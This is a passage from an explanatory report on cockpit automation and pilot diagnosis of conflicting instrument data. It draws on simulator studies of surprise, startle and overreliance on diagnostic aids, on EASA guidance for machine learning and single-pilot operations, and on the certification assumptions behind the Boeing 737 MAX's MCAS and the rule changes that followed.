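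A countdown of five to ten seconds before each of the assistant's actions gave the pilot time to check it and intervene. In some runs the pilot stayed in the seat throughout, and in others they were away from it and had to catch up. The researchers also varied how the assistant reported its actions, using text and colour, a recorded voice or throttle levers that moved by themselves. Two pilots flew six scenarios each and two flew eight.

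All four pilots found the pace too fast, although they had helped choose the timings in earlier workshops. They wanted to start a descent and talk to air traffic control first, and overheating oil did not seem urgent enough to justify the hurry. One described having to fly the aircraft while trying to work out what the computer was doing. Another found the voice calming but said it could drown out a radio call. The system also moved to shut down the engine before anyone had increased thrust on the other, so the aircraft sank below its assigned altitude.

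The pilots could not question a single step without turning the whole system off, which left them with a half-finished checklist. The pilots suggested longer delays, or a button to start the automatic steps when they were ready, which is close to what Reitsma built.

The two studies together suggest that pilots cope better with automatic steps if they decide when the steps begin. This conclusion is tentative because the tasks differed and the Cranfield study relied on interviews with four people. The pilots in the simulated A330 were also alone, so they had more to do from the start.

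The assistant was less capable than its name suggests. It was a fixed script without machine learning, and the simulator supplied the identity of each fault, so Saunders and colleagues could not measure how often it would diagnose a fault correctly. They also describe more ambitious designs from HAIKU, a European research project. One directs a startled solo pilot's attention to the most relevant instruments. Another helps crews choose a new route when storms or closed airports disrupt the flight.

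### What EASA asks of machine learning

A trained model might recognise combinations of symptoms for which nobody had written a message, which ECAM and EICAS can't do. But an engineer can read a rule in ECAM and test whether the software follows it, whereas the behaviour of a trained model depends largely on its data. EASA published guidance on this problem in 2024. It covers systems that assist a pilot and systems that share tasks with one, and its main demands on developers are as follows:

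- Define the conditions in which the model will operate.
- Show that the training and test data represent those conditions, including rare ones.
- Keep the test data separate from the training data.
- Finish the training before approval, so that the model does not go on changing in service.
- Detect when the aircraft is outside the conditions for which the model was trained.
- Give pilots an explanation they can understand and use in the time they have.

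The guidance is not binding, but in November 2025 EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Saunders and colleagues, EASA wants AI assistants to show their reasoning and to work with pilots rather than replace them.

Qantas 32 shows why representative training data is hard to obtain. The damage to 650 wires produced a combination of faults that no training set is likely to contain. Developers could train a model on simulated damage, but they would first have to imagine that damage, much as ECAM's designers had to imagine each fault. Detecting unfamiliar conditions would therefore matter as much as diagnosing familiar ones. Even if an assistant diagnosed 99 failures in 100 correctly, the crew facing the other failure would need some sign that the diagnosis might be wrong.

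The explanation has to be short as well as correct. On Air France 447, a useful explanation would have been that ice had probably blocked the speed probes, the pilot should hold the usual pitch and thrust, and the airspeed readings would return within minutes. The kind of dedicated warning BEA wanted studied could have conveyed this without machine learning.

### One pilot in the cockpit

Manufacturers have proposed using automation to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. For up to two and a half hours at a time, no second pilot would be in the other seat to notice a mistake or a conflicting display. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether this could be as safe as having both pilots at work.

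Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, a hydraulic system overheated over the Atlantic while the captain was out of the cockpit. The remaining pilot called the captain back and carried out the ECAM procedure alone. As the captain sat down, a second hydraulic system failed. Under the experiment's rules, captains could not help until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

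The pilots had little trouble diagnosing the faults, because ECAM identified both and its status page showed the consequences. Several said the task would have been much harder on an older Airbus. On a scale of 0 to 10, their median rating of mental workload was 7.9, but two pilots rated it 10 and two rated it 0. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because another alarm sounded.

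The pilots found it harder to decide where to go. Each crew also flew a scenario with a sick passenger, for 18 runs in all. In eight of those runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and four of those crews later changed the choice. One pilot picked Lisbon despite a strong tailwind on the only available runway direction, and realised the mistake while explaining the plan to the captain. Six of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule in the hydraulic scenario, usually to help with calculations or decisions.

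A clear ECAM message therefore made one pilot's diagnosis easier but did not replace the second pilot's judgement. The test also did not include a failure with conflicting sensors. Several crews said unreliable airspeed could be critical, though they thought it very unlikely on the A350 because of its backup speed calculations. Nine crews are too few to estimate how often a lone pilot would make a serious mistake.

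Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined these results with other experiments, a survey of pilots and earlier research. They identified three main obstacles:

- **Incapacitation.** In an earlier simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. No available device does this as reliably.
- **Waking up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, far longer than many of the emergencies described above.
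- **Cross-checking.** The researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for a second pilot who checks the first one's decisions and actions.

Failures that produce wrong data without an alert have been judged the hardest to detect. A second pilot can't guarantee protection against them, but often provides the first clue. On Birgenair 301 and Air France 447, a colleague spoke up early enough to make a difference, but the pilot at the controls failed to respond properly.

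EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not prove that the idea is unsafe. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several systems they were developing to support a lone pilot, so nobody outside the companies could judge how well those systems would work. In June 2025, AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further.

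## How well do pilots diagnose conflicting information?

An accident report describes how one crew reacted to a fault. In a simulator, researchers can give many pilots the same fault, change one thing about it and count the mistakes. In these experiments, airline pilots responded well to emergencies they had rehearsed and noticeably worse when the same emergencies came as a surprise. Automated diagnosis helped them when it was right, but a wrong diagnosis could leave them worse off than having none.

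### Rehearsed emergencies

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*, the emergencies were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each emergency had two versions, one that resembled the pilots' training and one that took place in unfamiliar circumstances.

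All 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar versions of the emergencies. With the unfamiliar ones, they reacted more slowly and often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which published the study. Geven's explanation was that pilots know which emergency is coming in ordinary drills, so they practise the response without practising how to recognise the need for it.

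When instruments conflict, pilots' main difficulty is recognising what is wrong. The memorised steps for unreliable airspeed are short, but they help only after a pilot has decided that the airspeed is unreliable. None of the 13 crews that BEA studied after the Air France 447 accident appear to have used them.

None of Casner's three emergencies was a sensor conflict, however, so his results apply to that problem only indirectly.

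### The same stall, expected and unexpected

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of surprise more carefully in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with advance warning and once without. Half had the surprise version first.

The pilots first had a briefing on the standard recovery and practised it on eight upsets, four of them stalls. The experimenters told them that the expected stall would happen as they passed a landmark. Before the unexpected one, the pilots believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were now testing illusions of motion. As the stall began, the experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. A sudden tailwind then cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds,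 while the trim quietly moved nose-up.

The team scored each recovery on four criteria, taken from the FAA's advice.

| Criterion | Pilots who met it, stall expected | Pilots who met it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle at least two seconds before using the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
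| Keep the nose down enough to stop the stick shaker and prevent it restarting | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, pilots met 2.3 of the four criteria when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. Fourteen pilots did worse in the surprise version and none did better.

The number of pilots fell from 16 to 6 on the second criterion, but not all of the other 14 pulled back. One pushed the column fully forward but failed because he also rolled hard to level the wings. Pulling back is still a danger, however. Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, told the Flight Safety Foundation (2010) that crews in a stall naturally tend to keep pulling.

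All 20 pilots recovered safely. They lost an average of 1,693 feet in the surprise version and 1,508 feet in the other. They took about two seconds longer to react when surprised, though part of that delay was probably because they were looking away from the instruments.

Landman and colleagues could not train the pilots to full proficiency, so more thorough training might make the skill more resistant to surprise. But these pilots had practised stalls minutes earlier, whereas an airline pilot may not have practised them for months. The pilots in the study also had accurate instruments, while a crew with a false airspeed reading has to recover from the surprise and then work out which instruments to believe.

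### Surprise and startle

Psychologists distinguish surprise from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened, and the person has to find a new explanation. Startle is the body's reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud alarm. A blocked probe can cause surprise without startle if the airspeed reading drifts slowly, while a false stick shaker at lift-off may cause both.

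The pilots in Landman and colleagues' experiment rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one. Startle ratings also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3, but anxiety and heart rates hardly differed between the two stalls, so fear seems unlikely to explain the poorer recoveries. One pilot said he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch".

A newer experiment points more towards startle. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026), Chen, Landman and colleagues had 26 professional pilots each fly eight short scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft. In one scenario, a bird hit the angle-of-attack vane just after take-off and set off a continuous false stall warning. While flying, the pilots listened to spoken numbers and clicked a button once for odd and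 twice for even. Pilots who reported more startle responded to the numbers more slowly. Surprise had no significant effect.

The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Clicking at numbers shows how much attention a pilot has to spare in the first half-minute, but not whether the pilot has worked out that an alarm is false. Surprise may mainly impair that diagnosis.

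The duration of startle matters when a crew has only minutes. Michael Gillen, whose study of startle training the Flight Safety Foundation described, cited research suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. Dutch researchers warned in a study for EASA that pilots may drop well-learned procedures during that time and do "the first thing that comes to mind".

### Finding an unannounced airspeed fault

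Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied a problem closer to conflicting information in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*. They put eight test pilots and eight airline pilots in an A320 simulator, where each pilot faced two faults or hazards that triggered an alert from the aircraft and one that did not.

| Event | What the aircraft announced | Timed until | Test pilots (mean) | Airline pilots (mean) |
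|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear after take-off | Flashing message and voice warning | Full thrust | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Jammed tailplane trim | Fault message | First press of the trim switch | 5.5 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Blocked pitot probes at 5,000 feet | Nothing | Aircraft level | 23.4 seconds | 42.6 seconds |

The test pilots reacted faster than the airline pilots only when they had to find the fault themselves. They also flew more accurately in the wind shear, missing the required pitch by an average of 2.3°, compared with 3.6° for the airline pilots. In the climb after the probes were blocked, the average errors were 7.7° for the test pilots and 10.4° for the airline pilots, both large for a procedure that depends on holding a set pitch.

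The table doesn't show that an alert saves 38 seconds, because the clock stopped at the first action for the announced events but ran until the aircraft was level for the blocked probes. The fault may also have taken time to show. If the simulator sealed the probes completely, as mud probably did on Birgenair 301, the indicated speed would have risen by only one or two knots a second in a normal climb. The comparison between the two groups is fairer, since both faced the same fault. But the test pilots had about 3,400 more flying hours on average, so their specialised training may not explain the whole difference.

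Even so, 43 seconds is a long time. On Air France 447, the long stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

These pilots were expecting something to go wrong, and an instructor sat beside them as the second pilot. In *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from NASA's own simulator work with unreliable airspeed. They wrote that the problem could still confuse highly skilled and trained pilots, even after years of industry work on training and checklists.

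Crews also appear to misdiagnose problems on real flights. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* reports that Boeing engineers studied 69 rejected take-offs and found that the crew had misinterpreted the cause in just over half. The cases came from an NTSB study of aircraft that ran off the runway after the crew rejected take-off at high speed. That study would not include crews who diagnosed the problem correctly and stopped safely, so the error rate among all rejected take-offs is probably lower.

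### When a machine makes the diagnosis

If pilots are slow to recognise a fault, a computer could do it for them. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested what happens when such a computer is sometimes wrong. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, and pilots must respond in opposite ways, by lowering the nose for a wing stall and pulling back on the controls for a tailplane stall.

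A study of icing compared three groups of nine pilots. One group had no aid, one had a status display that stated the icing condition, and one had a command display that told them what to do about it. Both displays improved the pilots' handling when the displays were right, but when the displays were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid. Performance suffered most with command displays and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.

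This is overreliance, which means acting on an aid's output without checking it against other evidence. The difference probably arises because a statement about ice is easier to check. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can check whether the aircraft is handling as if there were, but an order to pull back doesn't include the reason. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

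The flight director is a command display, and on Air France 447 its bars showed a command to hold the nose up while the aircraft was stalled. The incorrect fault message on the Lufthansa A321 in 2014 was closer to a status display, and the crew soon found that acting on it had no effect.

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies and plotted people's performance against the accuracy of their diagnostic aid. The break-even point was about 70% accuracy, below which people did worse on average than with no aid. Accuracy mattered more when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check the aid.

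A later experiment fits that estimate. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and only the two more accurate aids improved performance. They noted that people with an aid usually do much worse than they could by combining its judgement with their own in the best way.

Designers cannot simply use 70% as a target for a cockpit alarm, because real faults are so rare. Suppose that a fault occurs on a fraction $p$ of flights, and that an alarm detects a fraction $h$ of faults but also sounds on a fraction $f$ of healthy flights. The chance that a given alarm is genuine is

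$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{hp}{hp+f(1-p)}$$

If the fault occurs once in 10,000 flights and the alarm is right 99% of the time, both when the fault is present and when it is absent, then $p=0.0001$, $h=0.99$ and $f=0.01$. The result is about 1%, so about 99 alarms in 100 would be false, and pilots would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

The figures look very different once a disagreement has appeared, because the crew already know that something is wrong and the aid only has to identify the faulty side. An aid that is right 70% of the time would then be more accurate than guessing between left and right, but probably less accurate than a careful comparison with a working standby instrument.

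### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given task or took on a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The experiments used different tasks and scales, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a higher score, minus the number in which it went with a lower score, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means that every increase went with a lower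 score.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| How hard people felt they were working | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it broke down, though neither effect appeared in every experiment. Of the nine experiments that included a breakdown, three showed no effect of more automation when it failed, and one showed a slight tendency for it to help.

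The team thought that the danger increased most when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because the individual results indicate that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two members of the team had worked on both experiments. Sarter and Schroeder's icing study is also among the six, so it does not independently confirm the pattern.

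If the distinction holds, it favours integrated air data over more ambitious automation. Software that rejects a faulty airspeed reading analyses information, and the pilot still decides how to fly. MCAS and the Airbus stall protection also choose and carry out an action.

### The ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted this trade-off in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, though she also used examples from flying. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

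1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with them.
2. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves people with the tasks that were too difficult.
3. People lose skills they do not use. They also lose track of the current situation when they are only watching, and need time to catch up.
4. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
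5. The most reliable systems therefore need the most training, because they give people the least practice.

The fourth step has the strongest experimental support. In Landman and colleagues' experiment, surprise more than halved the number of recovery criteria that pilots met. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, airline pilots with blocked probes took most of a minute to level off. The pooled results support part of the third step, the loss of awareness, though not strongly.

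The experiments that Onnasch and her colleagues pooled provide little evidence about the loss of skill, because they compared people's performance within a study and most used students who were new to the task. Such students can lose track of what a machine is doing, but they have not built up skills over years that they could then lose.

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

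That result changes Bainbridge's argument, because the skill most at risk seems to be diagnosis, which a crew needs when instruments conflict, while manual flying skills hold up fairly well. However, a single session with sixteen pilots cannot show how quickly either skill fades.

### Can rarer failures make up for lost practice?

Bainbridge's critics can accept every step of her argument and still favour more automation, because failures may become rare enough to outweigh the crew's poorer performance in each one. Suppose that a crew-reconciliation design gives pilots conflicting data at a rate $r_1$, and that they mishandle a fraction $q_1$ of those cases. An integrated design gives them conflicts at a lower rate, $r_2$, but they mishandle a larger fraction, $q_2$. It also causes some harm by itself, at a rate $s$, when it accepts bad data without telling anyone. The integrated design is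 safer if

$$r_2q_2+s<r_1q_1$$

If pilots of the first aircraft mishandle one conflict in 20, the second aircraft would be safer if it passed on fewer than one conflict in 20 and $s$ were negligible, even if its pilots mishandled every conflict they received. The harm from lost skill is limited because $q_2$ cannot exceed 1. $s$ has no similar limit, and the frozen vanes on the XL Airways A320 show that it is not zero.

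Integrated air data also takes away less practice than Bainbridge's argument suggests. An autopilot takes over work that pilots would otherwise do on every flight, but sensor conflicts are so rare that few pilots would learn to diagnose them in service on any aircraft, including the 737. Pilots have to learn this in the simulator, with or without integrated air data.

In one experiment, pilots who had practised varied and unpredictable scenarios in a simulator coped better with a new surprise than pilots who had practised predictable ones. This supports Casner's advice to vary emergencies in training and sometimes take pilots by surprise. But Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and stranger as automation improves, so airlines cannot rehearse them all. The paper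 recommends teaching pilots to adapt as well as to follow procedures.

Clearer displays plausibly help, but this idea is less well tested. Onnasch and her colleagues found no evidence that a good display of the automation's state reduced the effects of a failure, but they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

### From the simulator to the cockpit

The effect of surprise probably carries over to real flights, and may be stronger there, because pilots in a simulator know they are being tested and cannot die. Wrong advice may also do more harm in airline service. The pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study used an aid that was wrong several times in one session, which gave them reason to distrust it, whereas an airline pilot might see the same system work perfectly for 20 years before it fails.

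A second pilot could make up for some of these weaknesses. The pilots in Landman and colleagues' study had no second pilot to tell them to lower the nose. Pooled results from students are the least certain guide to how an airline crew would perform, because airline crews have thousands of hours of experience and written procedures. One of the few pooled experiments with experts, a study of air traffic controllers, found that the degree of automation made no difference before or after a breakdown.

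The experiments are also too small to predict accidents. All 20 pilots in Landman and colleagues' study recovered from the unexpected stall, but even if one pilot in ten would fail to recover, a group of 20 would all recover about 12% of the time. An experiment of this size can therefore miss a failure rate far higher than an airline could tolerate.

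## What do the rules assume the pilot will do?

When Boeing assessed MCAS, the program that trimmed the noses of two 737 MAXs down in 2018 and 2019, it assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction at once and respond correctly. US rules allowed this assumption, which determined how much protection the design needed. But in simulator experiments, airline pilots took most of a minute to level off after a fault that triggered no alert, and surprise made them worse at recovering from a stall.

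### Severity and probability

To get an airliner approved, a manufacturer lists the ways its systems can fail, judges how serious each failure would be and shows that the serious ones are rare enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the severity classes and the highest acceptable average probability for each. The last column below applies those limits to an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

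| Class | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Most the fleet could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | One every 3 years |
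| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | One every 330 years |

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic outcome, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines. It may accept a figure up to three times the limit in the two most serious classes, and it does not accept a good figure alone as proof that a design is safe.

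### How a quick response lowers the class

The class depends on what the failure does to the flight, and that often depends on the pilots. Suppose a fault makes the tailplane trim the nose down:

1. If nobody intervenes, the aircraft dives into the ground. The failure is catastrophic, so the limit is one in a billion and no single fault may cause it.
2. The manufacturer assumes that the pilots will notice within seconds, trim back and switch off the trim motor.
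3. On that assumption, the failure only gives the crew more work, so the manufacturer classes it as major.
4. The limit rises to one in 100,000, and a design that depends on a single sensor may be acceptable.

The assumption therefore allows the failure to happen 10,000 times as often. If the failure occurs at a rate $\lambda$ and a fraction $q$ of crews do not stop it in time, the rate of crashes is

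$$r=\lambda q$$

If the fault occurs at a rate of $\lambda=10^{-5}$ per hour, keeping crashes below $10^{-9}$ per hour requires $q$ to be at most $10^{-4}$, so no more than one crew in 10,000 can respond wrongly. If one in ten did, crashes would be 1,000 times as frequent as the limit allows. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry pointed out that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. Without an estimate, a manufacturer that assumes a correct response in effect sets $q$ to zero.

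Designers have to rely on pilots to some extent. An aircraft that loses an engine on take-off needs someone to keep it straight, and all 18 pilots in Casner's experiment responded correctly to the familiar version of that emergency. It is reasonable to assume that pilots will respond correctly to a fault they practise and can easily recognise, but that assumption needs much stronger evidence when the same fault also sets off misleading alarms.

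### The test that left out the alarms

The American accident investigators examined how Boeing had applied these rules to MCAS. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement as major, even if MCAS moved the tailplane as far as it could. Boeing's assessment assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by using the controls normally
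- this would not take exceptional skill or strength
- they would immediately trim away any heavy control forces
- they would follow the memorised procedures they had learned in training.

Boeing made the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and those assumptions were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, so the weakness was partly in the rules.

Boeing tested how pilots responded when the tailplane of an engineering simulator moved at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would move it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing did not simulate a cause for the movement because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to evaluate the response whatever the cause.

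On the accident flights, a false angle-of-attack (AoA) reading triggered MCAS. It also started the stick shaker and made the captain's and first officer's displays show different speeds and altitudes. Neither the simulator test nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects. In March 2016, Boeing decided to change how MCAS worked at low speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same hazard classification.

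Three crews faced the full set of symptoms in service, including the crew that landed safely the day before the Lion Air accident. The NTSB found that they all responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. These three flights disprove an assumption that pilots will always respond at once. They are weaker evidence about why the crews delayed, because the Lion Air crews also had no training on MCAS, and Boeing had not tested the same tailplane movement with and without the alarms.

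### Four seconds

None of the four assumptions the NTSB listed covers how quickly pilots would respond. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the manufacturers' trade association GAMA, traces a commonly used response time to FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots wait at least one second to represent the time it takes to recognise a fault, then up to three more before they act. An international review of the MAX's certification found that manufacturers seemed to treat this as evidence that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds.

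A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it. The review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures for ordinary pilots, and several that contradicted them. In FAA experiments, pilots of small private aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. The airline pilots Casner studied also took much longer than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event.

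The delay in responding left the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 with more trim to recover. MCAS first moved the tailplane from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds, or about 0.28 units a second. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds would have had about 1.1 units to trim back. The crew made their first correction about 12 seconds after the movement began, when they had 2.5 units to recover, and they recovered only 0.3. The first officer called for the cutout switches 23 seconds later.

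### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account every alarm that might accompany a fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted makers of other airliners certified in the US to do the same, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable ways to test assumptions about pilots and to use those tests in certification.

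In its last two recommendations, the NTSB went beyond the assessment process. It asked the FAA to develop standards for systems that help pilots identify a failure and decide what to do first, and then to require such systems on airliners. The NTSB compared the MAX crews' position with that of the Air France 447 crew, who had also received a series of messages that did not lead them to the right procedure. BEA's recommendation on a dedicated warning was closed in February 2019, five weeks before the Ethiopian crash, with EASA's response rated "partially adequate".

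The FAA's own researchers had already described the problem in 1996, when they wrote that the variety of alarms after a major failure could make it hard for a crew to find the original fault.

In 2023, GAMA reported that manufacturers still had no guidance on how to check the pilot responses assumed in a safety assessment. It called for a method that used representative pilots, realistic operating conditions and surprise, and that covered the combined effects of a fault across the cockpit. GAMA then published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which deals with predicting crews' mistakes.

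### What Congress required, and what it waived

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Three of its provisions, which GAMA reprints, deal directly with assumptions about pilots:

- When a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner, its safety assessment must consider the effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times.
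- For new or amended designs with 30 or more seats, the manufacturer must support its assumed response times with test data or other technical evidence, and take account of expert opinion.
- Evaluations must include airline pilots with different levels of experience.

The requirement for evidence on response times takes effect only after the FAA has completed an expert review and issued regulations based on it.

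The act also barred the FAA from approving an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern alerting system that ranks messages and guides the crew. The 737 MAX had no such system. According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, the FAA had exempted the MAX from parts of the alerting rules after Boeing argued that the design was already safe and that compliance would add needless cost and training.

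Boeing missed the deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, so Congress changed the law in late December 2022. The alerting requirement now covers only designs whose makers applied for approval on or after 27 December 2020, so it excludes both models. In return, every MAX must eventually have a better angle-of-attack system and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

Congress thus gave up a general aid to diagnosis in exchange for protection against one type of fault. That fault had caused both accidents, so the exchange was reasonable for the MAX's most obvious weakness. But a MAX crew facing a different set of failures will still have to diagnose them from warning lights and a handbook.

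### The 2024 safety rule

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the certification rules, took effect on 26 September 2024. It applies the same basic criteria to most aircraft systems, and its general rule prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophic failure. The accompanying guidance counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. For example, if the same water could freeze two vanes, an engineer could not multiply their failure rates and claim that losing both was almost impossible.

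The rule also covers failures that nobody notices when they happen. Manufacturers must eliminate the significant ones where practical, or else limit how long they can remain hidden. The rule adds a further restriction when two failures would be catastrophic together and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The working group behind the rule had recommended a limit of one in 1,000 on the chance that the hidden failure was already present.

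Suppose a backup part fails once in a million hours without any warning. After $T$ hours without an inspection, the chance that it has already failed is about

$$P_{\text{hidden}}\approx10^{-6}\,T$$

so an airline would have to inspect it at least every 1,000 hours. If the main part also fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both in the hour before the inspection is about $10^{-3}\times10^{-6}=10^{-9}$. Without inspections, the chance that the backup had already failed would rise to about 2% after 20,000 hours, and the risk of losing both would be about 20 times as high.

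The 2024 rule brought American requirements closer to those Europe had adopted by January 2020. The FAA expected the extra cost to be minimal because manufacturers already had to meet the European requirements. The rule therefore had less effect on how the large manufacturers worked than on the American regulations themselves.

The rule does not set a realistic response time for pilots. The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis*, says a safety assessment should consider the alerts a crew would receive, their ability to detect the fault, the action required and the mistakes they might make. It also follows an instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document response times clearly. However, use of the guidance is voluntary. The NTSB noted that the older rule already called for an analysis of warnings and the crew's ability to detect faults, but Boeing's assessment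 of MCAS still left out the stick shaker. Clearer documentation will help most if someone at the FAA checks the assumed response time against a test.

### From two vanes to five monitors

In 2020, ahead of the new rules, the FAA required Boeing to compare the readings of the two AoA vanes before MCAS could trim the nose down. According to Aviation Week's *Enhanced Angle-Of-Attack System Set For 737-10 Flight Tests*, the readings must now be within 5.5° of each other. They differed by about 21° on Lion Air 610 and 59° on Ethiopian 302, so this check would have kept MCAS off on both flights.

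This comparison works without identifying the bad vane, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS, but it does not stop the false alarms. EASA initially wanted a third sensor. In January 2021, it let the MAX return to service after Boeing promised to develop a "synthetic" sensor that would use other data.

The FAA approved the resulting enhanced AoA system with the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026. When one of the system's five monitors detects a faulty vane, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" message appears so that the pilots don't have to run a long checklist. Boeing fed simulated failures into the system during flight tests, and its test pilot reported that the monitors caught them and displayed the right messages.

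Ryan reported that the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. Its approval set the deadlines for the rest of the MAX family: October 2027 for new aircraft and October 2029 for those already in service.

Boeing must pay for the changes, which include a new cockpit panel, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Until an aircraft receives these changes, its pilots will still have to identify a bad vane much as earlier crews did. EASA said in 2021 that aircraft already in service would get the upgrades, so airlines outside the US will probably receive them too.

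### A switch for the stick shaker

The new switch lets pilots stop a false stall warning that the monitors have missed. Boeing says Canada's regulator required the switch because the warning's noise and vibration make it harder to fly safely. As a temporary measure, EASA and the Canadian regulator allowed crews to pull the stick shaker's circuit breaker. The FAA objected that finding the breaker would distract pilots from flying.

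A switch within easy reach answers that objection but still relies on the crew's judgement. The stick shaker's warning was false on both MAX accident flights but genuine on Birgenair 301 and Aeroperú 603, and either of those 757 crews might have switched it off. The switch is safest to use once the aircraft has identified a faulty vane or the pilots have checked their speed against another source.

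### Would the monitors have caught every failure?

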